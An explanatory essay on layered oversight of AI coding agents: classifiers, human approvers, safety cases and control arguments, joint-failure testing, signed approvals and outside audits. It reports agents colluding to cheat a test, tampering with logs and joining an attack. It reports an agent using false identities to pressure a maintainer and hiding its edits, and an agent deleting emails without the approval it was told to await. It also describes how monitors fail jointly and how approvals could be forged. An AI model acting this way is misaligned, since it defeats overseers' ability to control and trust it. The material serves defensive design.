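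Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a rare test of people and a model on the same dangerous commands. Claude Code is a coding agent whose actions can be reviewed by its user or, in auto mode, by a *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It then gave the same commands to the classifier. The published counts imply the following.

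| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the classifier and the testers had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and only 5% of those it missed. Adding them to the classifier would therefore have cut its misses from 116 to 110, less than half the reduction expected under independence. The ratio of actual to expected joint misses, about 1.1, understates this loss because the testers missed so many commands overall. Even if they had caught none of the classifier's misses, the ratio would have been only 1.16.

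Anthropic sells this product. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so people with more to lose may block more of the dangerous commands. They may also block fewer over a long day, since the testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

### How a safety case treats shared causes

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers could use it. A developer lists the outcomes it must prevent and divides its models, software and staff into small groups. It then argues that no group could cause any of those outcomes, either alone or together with other groups.

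Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that an AI system is unable to do the harm, that it is unable to do it under the existing controls, or that it is trustworthy enough not to do it. Eventually, a developer might also rely on the word of a credible AI adviser. The company's four layers would support the second kind, a *control argument*, which assumes that the agent pursues its best available strategy against them.

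To combine probabilities, the paper uses a rule that holds whether or not failures are independent:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B has happened. In the worked example, the engineer misses 35% of all harmful changes, but 69% of those that both models missed. The safety case should use the 69% figure, which the company can get only by testing the engineer on harmful changes that both models missed.

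Repeated attempts also may not be independent, because the agent can learn how the controls work from an attempt that fails unnoticed. If the attempts are independent, and on each one the agent succeeds with probability s and the company catches it with probability c, the agent succeeds before anyone catches it with probability s / (s + c). With s = 1% and c = 19%, this is 5%. If practice raises s to 4% and lowers c to 6%, it becomes 40%. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest giving the agent a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its success.

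They also ask developers to rule out causes that could make many AI systems misbehave at the same time, before anyone can react. For example, models could pass one another a *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes a model ignore its rules. Many agents can also start cooperating. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, according to Greenblatt (2026). They tried to tamper with logs, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case that multiplied the agents' separate probabilities of misbehaving would have been badly wrong.

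Some specialists in older industries think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI safety cases mostly rely on tests that found nothing wrong with a finished system. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. Their criticism applies directly to shared causes of failure. For example, a company can easily give the agent a log it can't edit when first designing the system, but making that change is much harder once dozens of programs depend on the old log.

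Feakins and his co-authors also criticise Clymer and colleagues' proposal that outside experts write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. Authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution about the format, but assigning someone to look for shared causes of failure still seems useful, since the people who built the layers are likely to overlook the same ones.

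Later work has been more detailed than the early sketches. Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its work took six months, required information from hundreds of people and examined nine routes to catastrophe in about 60 pages (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*).

Joint failure is still a weak point in layered oversight. The newsletter savvymonk summarises Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model from the same family, supervised code edits and commands inside the company. Anthropic also acknowledged in the report that nobody had tested the whole monitoring system end to end. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's promise, in its safety framework, that "if one layer is compromised, others remain effective". The reviewers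 found no specific evidence for this and scored that part of the framework at 10%.

A company that buys its models also can't see how their developers trained them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that developers give customers an account of how each model fails and how an adversary might exploit it, as parts makers do in other safety-critical industries. With these accounts, the invented company could at least compare the known weaknesses of its two models.

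### Testing the layers together

Testing the layers together avoids any assumption about independence, but it takes many trials. If the true joint failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show that the layers jointly miss no more than one harmful change in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a joint failure, or about 47,000 in total if one occurs. Testing two layers separately takes far fewer trials, but it requires assuming that the layers fail independently, which separate trials don't test. Under that assumption, 300 trials of each layer without a miss would bound each miss rate at 1%, and multiplying the two bounds gives the same 0.0001.

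The main constraint is the engineer's time. At ten minutes per change, reviewing all 30,000 harmful changes would take 5,000 hours. But a joint failure requires the models to fail too, so the engineer only needs to be tested on the harmful changes they miss. If the models miss 1%, that is 300 changes. Mixing each one with nine genuine changes, so that the engineer doesn't expect every change to be harmful, brings the total to 3,000 reviews, or 500 hours.

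The trials also have to differ from one another. Thirty thousand rewordings of a hundred attacks provide little more evidence than a hundred trials, which would give a bound of 3%.

At least some of the planted changes should pass through the system the company actually uses, because a test version may have layers that the real one lacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Laboratory tests of the filters would not have revealed this, but sending a harmless test message through each route every week probably would have.

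Even a perfect result from 30,000 random trials is weak evidence that oversight will hold against an adversary who chooses the cases. If one harmful change in 100,000 always defeats every layer, there is a 74% chance that the trials never include such a change, yet an agent that discovers one can use it every time. More random trials would raise the chance of including one, but slowly and at great expense.

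The company therefore also needs people or AI systems that deliberately search for joint failures. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack its auto mode classifier, then strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared. Apollo then tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On that set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

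Holding back the second set was useful because it showed that the repair wasn't limited to known attacks. But Apollo attacked only one layer. For the invented company, the attackers should know the whole design and be free to alter the log, mislead the reasoning review and write persuasive messages to the engineer in the same attempt. The company should record how long the attackers take to get a harmful change past every layer. If they fail after three months, the company will know more about how much effort an attack requires, but it still won't have a probability to compare with the 0.0001.

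### An approval that the agent can't forge

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an AI agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The inbox was large, and the instruction seems to have dropped out of the agent's working memory. The agent began deleting emails, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The same article reports that researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding their authority in 19.2% of cases.

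An instruction to wait for approval works only if the agent follows it, so it is not a layer of oversight. The server that installs the code has to reject any change that arrives without an approval, whether or not the agent remembers the instruction.

The approval must also reach that server through a channel where the agent cannot write or impersonate a person. If the engineer approves changes by typing "yes" in a chat where the agent can post, the agent can type the "yes" itself. It may also invent colleagues who urge the engineer to agree.

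AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project during the July 2026 evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, but it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

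In the invented company, the engineer can sign each approval with a hardware key. The server accepts only signatures from keys on a list the agent can't edit. Each signature covers a *fingerprint* of the code, a short string computed from the code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one character. So the agent can't get approval for one version and install another. An expiry date on each approval stops the agent from using an old approval to reinstall code the company has since withdrawn.

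No key has a screen large enough to display a code change, so the engineer should read the code on a computer that the agent can't control and that fetches the code directly from storage. The engineer should then check that the fingerprint shown there matches the one on the key.

A signature doesn't show that the engineer thought about the change, and an engineer who never overrules the models isn't reviewing their work. Ghanem suggests recording the engineer's judgement before revealing the models' verdicts, planting faults to see how many the engineer catches unaided, and comparing how often the engineer overrules the models with how often the models are known to be wrong.

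Asking people for fewer, larger decisions may help. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This doesn't prove that people examine plans more carefully, since plans may contain more to object to, but it fits the decline in attention that Anthropic's testers showed.

Yue's rush to her computer shows that a stop command also needs a separate route. The company could let the engineer cut off the agent's access at the payment server, which would work even if the agent ignored every message.

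### What an outside auditor can see

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement starts in 2028 under a law signed in July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An outside auditor has less reason to overlook a problem than the developer's own staff do, but may still depend on the developer for access, records and payment.

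Earlier voluntary reviews relied partly on evidence from the developers. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It also had its own evidence, including measurements of how long a task the model could complete. But the rest of the nonpublic evidence came from Anthropic, and a reviewer can't easily notice that a record is missing if nobody mentions it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* likewise combined METR's own tests with information from the companies.

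After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is useful to readers, who couldn't judge the redactions themselves. But OpenAI still decided how long the investigators could stay.

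Reviewers who depend on a company for access can still criticize it. The internal and outside reviews of Anthropic's pilot report raised concerns that its main authors didn't all accept, and Anthropic published the reviews anyway. But a voluntary review may not happen at all. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi notes that a trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

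The most valuable thing an auditor can bring to the invented company is a record that neither the agent nor the staff could have altered. The auditor could get the payment records directly from the bank and compare them with the company's log, or plant harmful changes without warning the engineer. An annual audit may come eleven months after the harm. Clymer and colleagues also propose that auditors monitor continuously and withdraw approval if the safety case no longer holds.

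The worked example optimistically assumed that the auditor examined every change. If the auditor instead examined a random 500 of the year's 20,000 changes, a single harmful change would have a 2.5% chance of being in the sample. Even with 20 harmful changes, the sample would have a 60% chance of containing none.

### The price of separate layers

If the engineer spends ten minutes on each of 20,000 changes, the reviews take more than 3,300 hours a year, nearly two full-time jobs. The company could require approval only for the 1,000 changes that affect accounts and payments, which would take about 170 hours. Ghanem recommends letting an agent act alone within fixed limits when the action is easy to undo and an independent check exists, and predicts that auditing a sample of these actions will catch more errors than asking a tired person to approve them all. Nobody has tested this prediction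 directly. The agent could split a harmful change into pieces that each look too minor to need approval, so the company has to enforce the approval rule in software and keep checking some of the changes that don't require approval.

Reviewing false alarms can cost even more. The supervisor inside Anthropic flagged roughly 10,000 items a week. At five minutes per item, checking them all would take about 21 full-time reviewers. A second monitor from another developer would add its own false alarms, and the less its errors overlap with those of the first, the more it would add. A company can tune each monitor to raise fewer alarms, but the monitor will then miss more harmful changes.

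A different model may also be a worse reviewer. About 11 in 1,000 harmful changes get past all four layers of the redesigned system, assuming the new reasoning reviewer misses 20% of ordinary cases, as the old one does. If it missed 40%, the total would rise to about 14, still fewer than the 16 with the original model. At 60%, the total would be about 17, and the company should keep the original model even though it shares the monitor's blind spots.
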